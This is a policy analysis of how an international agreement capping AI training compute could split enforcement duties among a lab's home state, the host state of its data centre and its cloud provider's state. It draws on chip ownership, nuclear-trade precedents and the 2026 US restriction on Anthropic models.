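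CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, objects that the criteria don't protect customers against American law and entrench their dependence on the large technology companies, according to heise's *Criticism of BSI framework*. CISPE's members compete with those companies, but the legal point is sound for a cloud that an American company owns. The proposed EU Act is stricter at its top level, level 4. Hogan Lovells explains that a provider at this level must be free of control by any foreign country and must show that no such country effectively controls the design, maintenance or development of its software. S3NS and Bleu would struggle to show this while Google and Microsoft write their software.

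### Owning chips that America designed

All of these alternatives still depend on the United States for chips, because even a lab with its own data centre has to buy the next generation from Nvidia. Stanford HAI found that even local firms selling "sovereign" AI relied on foreign chips, factories, clouds or models, and it reports that US export controls delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. If Washington can decide whether a lab gets new chips, leaving the provider may seem an expensive way to exchange one form of American control for another.

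However, a provider can cut off rented chips at once, while an export ban leaves installed ones running. Suppose a lab owns 5,000 chips as fast as the H100, with ages spread evenly over a five-year working life. On average, they would have two and a half years left. Running at 40% utilisation until they wore out, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for about fifteen training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. The later models would lag well behind the frontier, but the lab would have years to negotiate, find other chips or wait for a new US government.

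Owning chips gives a lab this protection only if nobody can disable them remotely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Some members of the US Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location, and the same mechanism might eventually support a remote lock. Large clusters also need replacement parts and software fixes, so a lab cut off from Nvidia's support would lose some capacity before its chips wore out.

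Software subscriptions can undo part of the advantage of buying chips. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, argue that companies selling technology by subscription can turn it off at the source when a government or institution displeases them. A lab that buys its chips but manages them with software that needs a monthly licence check from America still has some of the vulnerability of a lab that rents. It should find out which of its programs would still start without contact with the supplier.

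Whether owning chips is worth the cost depends on what the lab fears. An owner pays for the data hall, the power connection and the hours when the chips sit idle, and its chips lose value when better ones arrive. Contracts with two cloud companies are a cheaper way to protect the lab against a commercial dispute. If the lab fears a US government order, its second contract has to be with an operator that could safely ignore the order, and owning a cluster becomes easier to justify.

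### What open weights protect

Once a model's weights are published, people can keep using it, because no order to a cloud company will delete the copies they have already downloaded. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that small language models run on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful servers. Users therefore have far more options than a lab that needs a training cluster. Stanford HAI finds that open weights reduce but do not end dependence on suppliers, since running them at scale usually takes proprietary hardware and cloud services.

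Publishing the weights helps the lab less than it helps its users. The lab keeps its own copy either way, and a copy stored with a second provider would let it restart its service just as well. Publishing protects customers and the home state if the lab itself fails.

Open weights from other labs are more useful to a lab in trouble. Mistral, for example, will host outside models on its platform, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A lab without a large cluster could adapt such a model and offer it under its own name, much as AI Singapore did with an Nvidia model, using 32 chips. It would keep its engineers and customers, but another company would have chosen the model's design and most of its training data. The lab would still need a large cluster to train a new model of its own.

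## Assigning the duty to restrain a lab among the states involved

The French government does not fully control a French lab that trains on an American cloud, and the US government has little control over a French lab that owns its machines. The drafters of a restraint agreement must still decide which government is in breach if the lab trains a model larger than the agreement allows.

An agreement could cap every training run at 10^26 FLOP. This is a hundred times higher than the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it has a precedent in the Diffusion Rule, which the US government dropped before enforcing it. CSIS (2025), an American think tank, explained that the rule defined the frontier as 10^26 FLOP and aimed to keep its middle group of countries at least a generation behind. Governments in that group, such as those of Poland and the UAE, may suspect that a cap enforced through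 American companies is also meant to keep them behind.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule makes the lab's home state responsible. France would have to keep French labs under the cap wherever they train, and it could punish them because their directors live in France. A lab couldn't escape the duty by switching from rented chips to its own, or by moving its training from Sweden to Norway. But France might never learn of a breach. The data centre's operator has the usage records, French inspectors can't enter a Swedish data centre without permission, and the lab has a reason to lie.

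A home-state rule also gives labs a reason to change nationality, as shipowners do when they register their vessels in Panama or Liberia. Moving a lab is harder because its researchers would have to move too. But a lab could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and train models in that company's name while its engineers stayed in Paris. Drafters can close most of this loophole by assigning the duty to the state where the ultimate parent company is based and the state where its leaders work. If these are different states, both should be responsible for restraining the lab.

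A host-state rule assigns the duty to the state where the computers are located. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states can regulate computing more easily within their own territory than abroad, where their laws are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. Regulators could check a customer's compliance when its code and data arrive at the data centre. This might even give some influence to countries that have neither leading labs nor a large market.

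A lab can move a training run to another country more easily than it can move a data centre. It could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP in Sweden, copy the checkpoint to Norway in an hour or two, and do another 6 × 10^25 there. The finished model would have used more compute than the cap allows, but neither host would have seen a run above the cap. Hosts also compete for data centres, so a government might hesitate to question a large customer closely.

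If the duty falls on the provider's home state, the United States is responsible for everything that runs on American-operated clouds. It would have good evidence and could act fast, because its companies keep the records and can suspend an account within minutes. But this rule does not cover labs that run their own machines, and it gives labs a reason to buy them, so it would cover fewer large labs over time.

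It also creates a conflict of interest, since the United States would be policing its own labs' competitors. Richardson and colleagues suggest that American policymakers could encourage companies to keep operating data centres in strategic locations. Under a provider rule, such encouragement would help enforce the treaty, but other governments would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary industrial policy.

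The remaining option is to make all these states responsible at once. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility already allow an injured state to hold each state to account when several are responsible for the same wrongful act. A joint rule has the widest coverage, because the lab stays bound even if one government is careless. However, each government may wait for another to act, and operators that fear penalties from two governments may turn away customers who are well below the cap. A lab that wants to avoid the rule altogether will look for home, host and provider states, none of which is a member.

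A joint duty works better if each state has a specific task. France could be responsible for the result, so that it breaks the treaty if a French lab exceeds the cap. The United States would have to make its operators report large customers and suspend any that break the rules, and Sweden would have to let inspectors in. After a breach, investigators could establish which government had failed to carry out its task.

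### Who is bound when only some states join

The value of each country's membership depends on how the lab gets its computing. Three hypothetical French labs illustrate this. Each uses 20,000 chips in France, all as fast as the H100. The renter gets every chip from an American cloud company. The mixed lab, described earlier, gets 12,000 chips from an American operator and 3,000 from a French one, and owns the other 5,000. The owner runs all its machines itself. The example assumes that each member state enforces the cap with every power it has.

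| Members | Renter | Mixed lab | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and France | Bound, and either state can stop the run | Bound; France can stop the whole run, the United States 60% of the chips | Bound by France; the United States can only withhold new chips |
| United States only | Bound in practice, because the operator must stop the run | Slowed from about five months to at least a year | Free until its chips wear out |
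| France only | Bound in law, but an American company has the usage records | Bound in law, with the records for 60% of the chips at an American company | Bound in law, and French inspectors can check the site |
| Neither | Free | Free | Free |

If only the United States joins, French law places no limit on any of the three labs. The renter is still bound, because its operator may not host a run above the cap. The mixed lab loses 12,000 of its 20,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, all 20,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, whereas the remaining 8,000 would need a year at best, and the lab's own 5,000 would need 19 months. That delay is serious but well short of the three years that Seferis and Fist would accept as a success against evasion. The owner is unaffected. American membership alone therefore gives every ambitious French lab a reason to buy its own machines.

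France's membership is enough to bind all three labs on the day the law takes effect. France can order a lab to stop without usage records, but it needs them to discover that the lab is breaking the cap. It can question the renter and measure the electricity that enters the building, but the figures that would expose a false answer are in the billing system of an American company whose government has made no commitments. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, applicable from August 2026, lets prosecutors order a cloud company that serves European customers to produce records wherever it stores them. The regulation covers only criminal cases, so to use it France would have to make breaking the cap a crime, and probably a serious one.

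"Free" in the bottom row means free of any duty under the treaty. Other members might still refuse to sell the lab chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits "Protective Actions" against non-members as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes. Its governing council starts with the United States and China as its only members, so a treaty without the United States would have to be a different one, perhaps among middle powers.

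### When the machines are in a third country

If all the machines were moved to Sweden, France would lose its right to enter the building and read the meter, so French inspectors would find it hard to check even the owner. The United States would have the same power over the operator as before.

Swedish membership has the opposite effect to American membership. If Sweden is the only member, it can stop the owner's run by sending officials to the data centre, and the owner can't quickly move 20,000 chips to another country. But the renter's run could resume within days if its operator has free capacity in Norway or Texas. A treaty that includes both Sweden and the United States therefore restrains both labs, even if France stays out.

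Chinese companies already rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months. Under a home-state rule, China would answer for a training run on machines that its officials can't inspect. Japan would answer for it under a provider rule, and also under a host-state rule if the machines are in Japan.

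The United States, which supplied the chip designs, would have no duty under any of the four rules. It would still have a say, because its own November 2026 rule requires a data centre to have a licence to keep serving such a large Chinese customer. A drafter who wants the chip supplier's help would have to name that state separately.

### What existing proposals provide

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. To be certified, a state would have to license large models, the firms that train them and the operators of large data centres. The paper's example thresholds are 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. Operators could not serve unlicensed labs and would have to report customers who train frontier models. Regulators could use those reports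 to spot a training run split between providers.

The lab's home state would impose the penalties. If it lacked the staff to monitor its labs, the international organisation could monitor them at the state's request. This is close to a rule that makes the home state responsible and has operators assist it. It leaves open whether Sweden or the United States would license an American company's data centre in Sweden.

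Members would enforce the scheme through trade, by refusing imports of products that rely on AI trained in uncertified countries. A French lab that trained in an uncertified country would lose access to members' markets even if France itself were certified. Labs would then have a commercial reason to avoid lax host countries, which neither a French nor an American order can give them.

Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fail. A ship's home state has the main responsibility, but every port the ship visits can enforce the standard. Trager and colleagues are more wary of letting a leading state monitor foreign firms directly. They expect this to be controversial and warn that it could make certification less attractive.

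The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closer to a joint rule, though it doesn't state one explicitly. Article IV forbids a member to permit oversized runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", a duty that best fits the lab's home state. Article V requires members to place the large chip clusters within their jurisdiction in declared facilities, which is a duty for the state hosting the chips. Article VII lists operator declarations as one way to verify what the chips are doing.

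If a French lab trains a model on an American cloud in Sweden, the same run could be reported three times. Any run above 10^22 FLOP must be reported before it starts, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the training site. A member that discovers an illegal run must also halt it, but France could halt one in Sweden only through the lab's directors.

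The draft is much clearer on banned research. The notes to Article VIII describe a company in one jurisdiction that employs someone in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each state must prevent the part that happens under its authority. The article forbids members to assist such research by, among other things, hosting it or supplying controlled chips, so it would cover both the host state and the provider's home state. A drafter could extend this provision to training runs. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, presents the draft as only one example of such an agreement, so it is open to improvement.

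Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to a non-member, but the non-member's labs could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If France stayed out, a French lab could rent a cluster in Sweden and train up to the cap, but it would struggle to replace its own chips at home. This would reverse the incentive that a provider rule creates. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on remote access as a possible further step. A ban would put more pressure on France to join, but it would also push French labs back towards machines that nobody monitors.

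*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. Their tools would include controls on chips and cloud computing. France would presumably be a member, so it would be responsible for its own labs, and the coalition would use its power over cloud companies mainly against labs in non-member countries. This is politically easier than asking France to accept American enforcement, but it doesn't help France obtain an American company's records.

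### Supplier consent in the nuclear trade

O'Keefe's model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, which led to today's system of nuclear trade and inspection. That system includes well-developed rules on what a supplier may demand after exporting its goods.

The United States exports reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act. The buyer normally needs American consent before it enriches the material further, reprocesses it to extract plutonium or passes it to another country. The consent requirement also covers plutonium that the buyer produces from American fuel. One batch can require consent from several suppliers. If an American plant enriches Australian uranium, for example, the eventual buyer needs consent from both governments before reprocessing it.

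A supplier can also consent in advance. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States gave Japan long-term approval to reprocess nuclear fuel at listed plants, so Japan did not have to ask each time. A French lab would want similar approval, because it can't plan a five-month training run if Washington might refuse permission in the fourth month. The treaty could give advance consent to every run below the cap.

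India's Tarapur power station is a less successful example. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply its fuel, but stopped after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress tightened the export law in 1978. France took over the supply in the early 1980s. India disputed the American claim to a veto over reprocessing, yet left the spent American fuel in storage for years. The veto kept some force after the supply ended, but it couldn't prevent India from finding another supplier.

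American chip controls already resemble this system, since the November rule still applies to a chip in a French-owned data centre. But India and Japan had signed agreements that set out the supplier's rights, whereas the United States imposed its chip rules on France without asking. A treaty could turn those rules into terms that both governments had negotiated.

The nuclear comparison is weaker for rented computing. The lab never takes possession of the chips, so the American government does not need a consent right that follows them. It can have the operator close the account, which is quicker than any remedy in the nuclear trade. But closing the account does not recover a model the lab has already downloaded. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place, and the copy may not show whose chips produced it. A consent right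 over weights would be almost impossible to enforce once the lab had its own copy.

Reprocessing is also easier to inspect than AI training because it requires a specialised plant, whereas a lab can train an illegal model on the same machines that served lawful users the day before.

Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan as an example for a host or home state that cannot join the main AI treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. France could similarly accept inspections of its labs while staying outside the AI treaty. The French parliament might prefer this to a treaty in which only the United States and China hold vetoes.

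### Clauses the agreement would need

Operators should send the same report to their own government and to the lab's home state, so that neither depends on the other to pass it on. The duty to report could begin when a customer has enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP within 90 days at their full rated speed. That is a tenth of the cap and takes about 1,300 H100s. The report should give the customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use, but no code or data. Trager and colleagues warn that governments may try to use monitoring to learn rival firms' secrets, and a French lab has good reason to worry about this when the American government receives the report.

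France's blocking statute makes an exception for treaties, so the treaty clause could authorise the reports that go to Washington. The host state's inspectors would have to supply the figures for machines that a lab runs itself. The treaty also needs a central office to add up each lab's computing use across all its providers.

Conflicting orders are a harder problem. The United States might tell an American operator to suspend the renter while France insists that the run has used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and is lawful. A rule that the operator must always obey an order to stop would protect the cap, but it would also let the United States halt any French run on a pretext. If France's decision always prevailed, the operator would have to keep serving a lab that might be cheating with its government's help.

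The chips are slow enough to allow a compromise. If Paris is right about the total, the renter's 20,000 chips need another 72 days to reach the cap at 40% utilisation, and 29 days even at their full rated speed, so a panel that must rule within 14 days can decide before the lab could break the treaty. The run should continue until the ruling unless the operator's records show that it could pass the cap before then. In that case the operator should suspend the run at once, and the suspension should lapse if the panel misses its deadline.

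Who settles a dispute matters as much as how quickly it is settled. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, which is fast enough. But an unresolved dispute then goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. If France complained about an American order, the United States could veto the Council's decision. The treaty needs a panel that excludes the disputing states, or at least a rule that they can't vote on their own case.

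The same draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and 12 months' notice before a state withdraws, but it sets no notice period for cutting off a cloud customer. A lab that loses access for commercial or political reasons should have time to copy its work and find another cluster. Thirty days would usually be enough to copy the files and begin the search. A lab suspected of exceeding the cap should get no warning, because it could copy the checkpoint in as little as two hours and then finish the run elsewhere.

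In a suspected breach, the operator should stop the job, preserve the files and tell the lab's home state at the same time. If the panel clears the lab, the lab should get back the same number of chips and resume from its last checkpoint. The treaty should also protect operators from breach-of-contract claims when they obey a valid order. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years, so these claims could be large.

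When a lab transfers a checkpoint to a new operator, the old operator should certify how many FLOP went into it, and the new one should start its count from that figure. A lab then couldn't reset the count by doing half the run in Sweden and half in Norway. If a lab moves its legal seat, its old home state should remain responsible until another member accepts the duty in writing. Otherwise France, for example, could end its responsibility by letting a troublesome company leave.

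A move to a country outside the treaty is harder to prevent. Members can block the export of the lab's chips, as the draft treaty already would in most cases. But a lab that has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP can send the checkpoint abroad in an afternoon and pass the cap after about three more months of training on 3,000 H200s. The treaty could forbid such transfers, and France could prosecute any directors who stayed behind.

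## What each state gives up and what it would want in return

What a government can reasonably ask for in return for joining a restraint agreement depends on what it gives up. A state gives up only what it could have done without another state's consent. Once Washington forbids American cloud providers to host very large training runs, France gives up nothing by promising not to do such runs on their machines.

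### What France could do alone

The mixed lab from the earlier examples uses 20,000 chips in France, all as fast as the H100, and rents 12,000 of them from an American operator. A 60-day run on all its chips at 40% utilisation would use about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so an agreement with a cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid it. If the United States joins and France stays out, the lab can still do the run on its other 8,000 chips, but it will take 150 days.

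| Chips the lab can use | Days for the run | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 60 | 6.1 |
| The 8,000 with no American operator | 150 | 2.4 |
| Only the lab's own 5,000 | 240 | 1.5 |
| 3,200, after three years without new chips | 375 | 1.0 |

If the United States joins the agreement, the lab loses 3.7 of its six yearly runs, whether or not France joins. If France joins too, it gives up the other 2.4. If members also refuse to sell chips to non-members, as they normally would under the draft by Scher and colleagues, France has less to give up each year it stays out.

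French negotiators could object that this result depends on who signs first. If France had signed first, it would have given up all six runs, and the American signature would have changed nothing for this lab. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed avoiding this problem by averaging each party's contribution over every possible order of joining. By his method, France gives up 70% of the lab's large runs and the United States gives up 30%.

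The low French figure also depends on the United States having joined the agreement. The US government has let Mistral rent American machines since 2023. If it stayed outside the agreement and there were a 10% chance that it would stop Mistral, France would give up about 94% of Mistral's large runs by signing.

A state can also lose from an agreement without conceding anything. AI Singapore adapts Nvidia's open models on a few dozen chips and does no training runs near the cap. If the cap stopped Nvidia from training better models, Singapore would lose the next model it could build on, though it never had a say in what Nvidia trained. It could fairly ask for help, but it has no runs that large to give up in exchange.

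### Whether dependence lowers the price

Other governments might pay France to forgo training runs. If its labs depend on foreign cloud providers, France has less to give up, so it can expect a smaller offer but may also accept one. Had the United Arab Emirates joined the agreement when its flagship lab was training Falcon in Amazon's cloud, it would have given up little more than the option to build its own cluster.

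This reasoning works if the other members mainly fear French competition, because a lab that needs 150 days for a run is a weaker competitor than one that needs 60. It works badly if they fear the model itself, because a three-month delay doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Those governments care whether a French lab can break the cap at all, so a country with a modest cluster could ask for nearly as much as a country with a huge one. Only a country whose labs rent all their computing power would have almost nothing to offer.

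A modest cluster is cheap by government standards. At 40% utilisation, about 320 GB300s reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. Mistral borrowed roughly $60,000 for each of its GB300s near Paris, so 320 would cost around $20 million, plus the hall, the power and a team that knows how to train a large model. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the GB300s would cost about $190 million.

### Building before bargaining

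A government that expects something in return for restraint therefore has a reason to build its own cluster before it negotiates. If the mixed lab replaced its 12,000 rented chips with chips it owned, France could do all six runs without American consent. The lab would need about 4,800 GB300s, which would cost a little under $300 million. Each country that did this could demand more for signing, and would add to the clusters that inspectors have to watch.

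Paying to reduce something can encourage people to produce more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, chemical plants could sell credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms when they make a common refrigerant. Some plants seem to have produced more of the gas so that they could destroy it, and the EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

Drafters could avoid this by basing any payment on the chips a country had at a fixed date in the past. That would favour France, which already has some, over Poland or Indonesia, which would get little because they have never installed any. Governments that expected the talks might also install more chips before the date was chosen.

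Many states are building anyway, mostly for other reasons. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic developers. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recommends new European data centres partly as "negotiating leverage", but the leverage is for access to American models, and the centres would also host American labs. Such sites would give France more power over other labs' training runs but would not increase the training a French lab could do alone.

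A country may not need full independence for this purpose. Portulans Institute argues that a small pool of computing shared by several countries can make dependence reversible. During a cut-off, the members would move their most important work to the pool and use it while they negotiated their return. The pool could also be large enough to exceed a cap of 10^25, so besides protecting its members from Washington, it would give them something to offer in a restraint agreement.

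### What the United States gives up

The United States would give up its own labs' large training runs, which are worth far more than anyone else's. As the cloud provider's home state, it would also have to restrict its companies' paying customers. The 12,000 chips that the mixed lab rents bring in about $210 million a year, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

The operator wouldn't lose all of that, because the lab and other customers could still use the chips for smaller runs and for serving users. Computing has been scarce enough to make this other demand significant. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent machines from a competitor, xAI. But a cap that applied to everyone would reduce demand for very large clusters, and rents would probably fall. If they fell by a quarter, the operator would lose about $53 million a year on these chips.

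American companies might suffer more from a loss of trust. Discussing the June cut-off, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that "we won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch them off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). An agreement would turn the power to cut off customers into a standing duty, and a European buyer might not care that a treaty authorised the cut-off.

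Washington could therefore ask other members to treat a cut-off under the agreement as lawful, and not to penalize American companies for it when awarding public contracts. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could accommodate this, because it accepts foreign orders to disrupt a service where European law accepts them.

| State | What it gives up once the others have joined | What it might want in return |
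|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own labs' large runs, and some income from foreign customers | The same restraint from others, and open markets for its cloud companies |
| South Korea | The large runs its labs do on Korean machines | Access to the best permitted models, and new chips |
| France | The slower runs that its labs can do without an American operator | The same, and a say in cut-offs |
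| Sweden | Some demand for its data centres | Other work for them, perhaps a shared facility |
| A state whose labs rent everything | The option to build | Assured computing and models |

### Bargaining power beyond the chips

Europe and Asia may have more to offer than the number of chips they own suggests. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are important to the chip supply chain, and argues that no export control system for frontier AI will work without them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so a restraint agreement that tracks chip production would need Dutch help even if the Netherlands owns few chips.

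AI Frontiers also lists energy, data-centre sites and revenue as sources of leverage. A lab that earns much of its income in Europe has a reason to lobby in Washington against restrictions. AI Frontiers says Nvidia was previously allowed to sell chips to China because of the size of the Chinese market.

Much of this power is slow to use and hard to target. An American operator can suspend a lab's service within minutes, while a Dutch ban on new lithography machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, and would also hurt Taiwanese factories and European buyers. ASML's most advanced machines also contain American parts, so Washington has some control over them too. The leverage is also divided among governments, so France can't use Dutch bargaining power to help a Paris lab unless the EU negotiates as a bloc, in which case the Netherlands will want a share of the gains.

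The United Arab Emirates had little independent capacity to train models, so it offered to limit its choice of partners instead. According to the Tony Blair Institute, it accepted export controls and limits on its cooperation with China in return for secure access to advanced American computing.

### What governments asked for in June 2026

The order that took two Anthropic models offline gave American allies a reason to bargain. The episode is an imperfect guide to negotiating a restraint agreement, because the order concerned finished models and the allies had no treaty to offer. It still shows what they asked for when Washington used its power without consulting them.

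The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government spent a weekend lobbying the White House, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. That quote comes from one anonymous source, though City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials thought a worldwide reversal was more likely than special treatment. They were right about Fable, which became available again to everyone on 1 July.

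At the G7 summit in Évian, which opened three days after the order, delegates tried a broader approach. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that they raised with the Commerce Secretary a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

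Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington took the dangers of frontier models seriously, but he called keeping them for Americans a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, as WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democratic nations to have access so that they could protect their critical infrastructure. He also wanted common testing standards modelled on those of aviation and shipping. His remarks are on his office's website, PMIndia.

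In Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026), the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, says that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify".

| Government | What it asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | An exemption | A refusal, then Fable along with everyone else |
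| EU | Access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency | Access, by September |
| France | A scheme for trusted partners, and common standards | A plan for a platform among democracies |
| India | Access for democratic nations | Fable along with everyone else |
| Canada | Mainly, less reliance on American providers | Nothing that Washington had to grant |

The G7's results were modest. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI on the economy, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron listed nine unanimous statements, none devoted to frontier models. He announced that ministers would meet in September to finish work on a platform where democracies could set standards and share information about security risks.

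The EU pursued its own request the longest. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in early June, but the agency probably did not get access that month. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes the two sides as still discussing terms, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some reports, including The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), state instead that ENISA had access and lost it.

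In late June, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, raised the matter with the Trump administration. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. Selected partners had received it three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

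It is unclear how much the diplomacy achieved. Washington lifted the order after Anthropic made concessions, and it restored Mythos to American organisations first. A Commission spokesman credited the EU's engagement with Anthropic for ENISA's access and didn't mention Washington. No government is known to have won an exemption during the eighteen days the order was in force. The Netherlands and Japan had all their leverage over chip production throughout, but too little time to use it.

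### Access, a say and shared machines

These requests suggest what would persuade a dependent state to join a restraint agreement. Guaranteed access to models comes closest to what governments sought in June. A useful guarantee would specify when access begins, for instance that members' cybersecurity agencies get a new model on the same day as American agencies. A guarantee for computing could let members rent a stated number of chips for runs below the cap, at the price American customers pay.

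A say in decisions to cut off access would matter more to a lab in the middle of a training run. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access to AI before they escalate. Such a group could have conveyed Britain's objections to Washington sooner, but Washington could still have ignored them. The dependent state needs a vote on cut-offs, or an independent panel whose ruling binds the operator.

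Members could also share machines. AI Frontiers suggests following the model of the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought and built together. A jointly owned data centre with staff from several countries would be harder for any one government to close.

Joint ownership isn't enough if one state controls the site, as Iran found with Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France. Iran bought a stake in the 1970s, fell out with the West after its 1979 revolution, and never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

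### A fuel bank for computing

The nuclear industry has tried to solve the same problem with a reserve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. The reserve opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. Donors including the United States, the EU and the United Arab Emirates contributed about $150 million to pay for it.

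A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank if its supply has failed in exceptional circumstances and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must accept full IAEA inspections and have no unresolved breach. The agency's director general decides, so a supplier that has cut the country off can't block the sale on its own. The buyer pays the market price and keeps its right to enrich uranium.

The bank is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, but it is uncertain whether it does. The Emirates had already renounced enrichment in 2009, in an agreement with the United States. No country is known to have bought from the bank, though an unused reserve can still reassure a government.

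A computing reserve could work under similar rules. If an American operator cut off a lab that had not broken the cap, an international body would let the lab continue on the reserve's machines. Replacing the mixed lab's 12,000 rented chips would take the same 4,800 GB300s, which would cost nearly twice as much as the whole fuel bank, and a reserve of that size would have room for only one lab.

Uranium also keeps for decades, whereas chips lose most of their value within a few years. The reserve would have to buy new machines regularly and keep them busy, perhaps with public research that could pause if a lab needed the machines in an emergency. Most of the new machines would come from Nvidia, an American company, so a long dispute with Washington would leave the reserve with aging machines.

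Models are easier to store. An international body could hold the weights of the best permitted models and serve them to members if the developer's government cut off their access. A restraint agreement would help, because a stored model goes out of date more slowly when nobody may train a much larger one. The obstacle is the risk of theft, which would make American developers reluctant to store a model like Mythos abroad and might lead their government to forbid it.

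### Whether a promise by the United States is credible

Without such a reserve, a dependent state must rely on Washington's promises, and recent American policy has changed quickly. Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule's chip quotas after four months and the June order after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach volatile and describes this volatility as a barrier to international cooperation. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the administration also has a programme that offers foreign buyers of American AI faster export licences. The June order cut off the kind of customer that programme was meant to attract.

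Kerry was acting commerce secretary during an earlier loss of trust, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The Obama administration published more about its intelligence gathering and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's Court of Justice has still twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. A president can revoke an executive order, and a later president may withdraw from a treaty.

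The United States has reasons to keep a promise of access. Its companies want foreign customers, and under a restraint agreement it would need other states' inspectors and records. Those reasons are strongest in ordinary times, but the promise has to hold in a crisis, when a president believes a foreign lab has become dangerous and losing some cloud revenue seems unimportant.

France would therefore do better to ask for assets it can hold than for stronger wording. These could include chips in a data centre whose operator takes no orders from Washington, or stored weights that an international body can release. Installed chips would keep running for years after a cut-off, so France would need to trust Washington only to supply replacements. The United States could reasonably insist that inspectors watch those machines, since France could also use them to break the cap.
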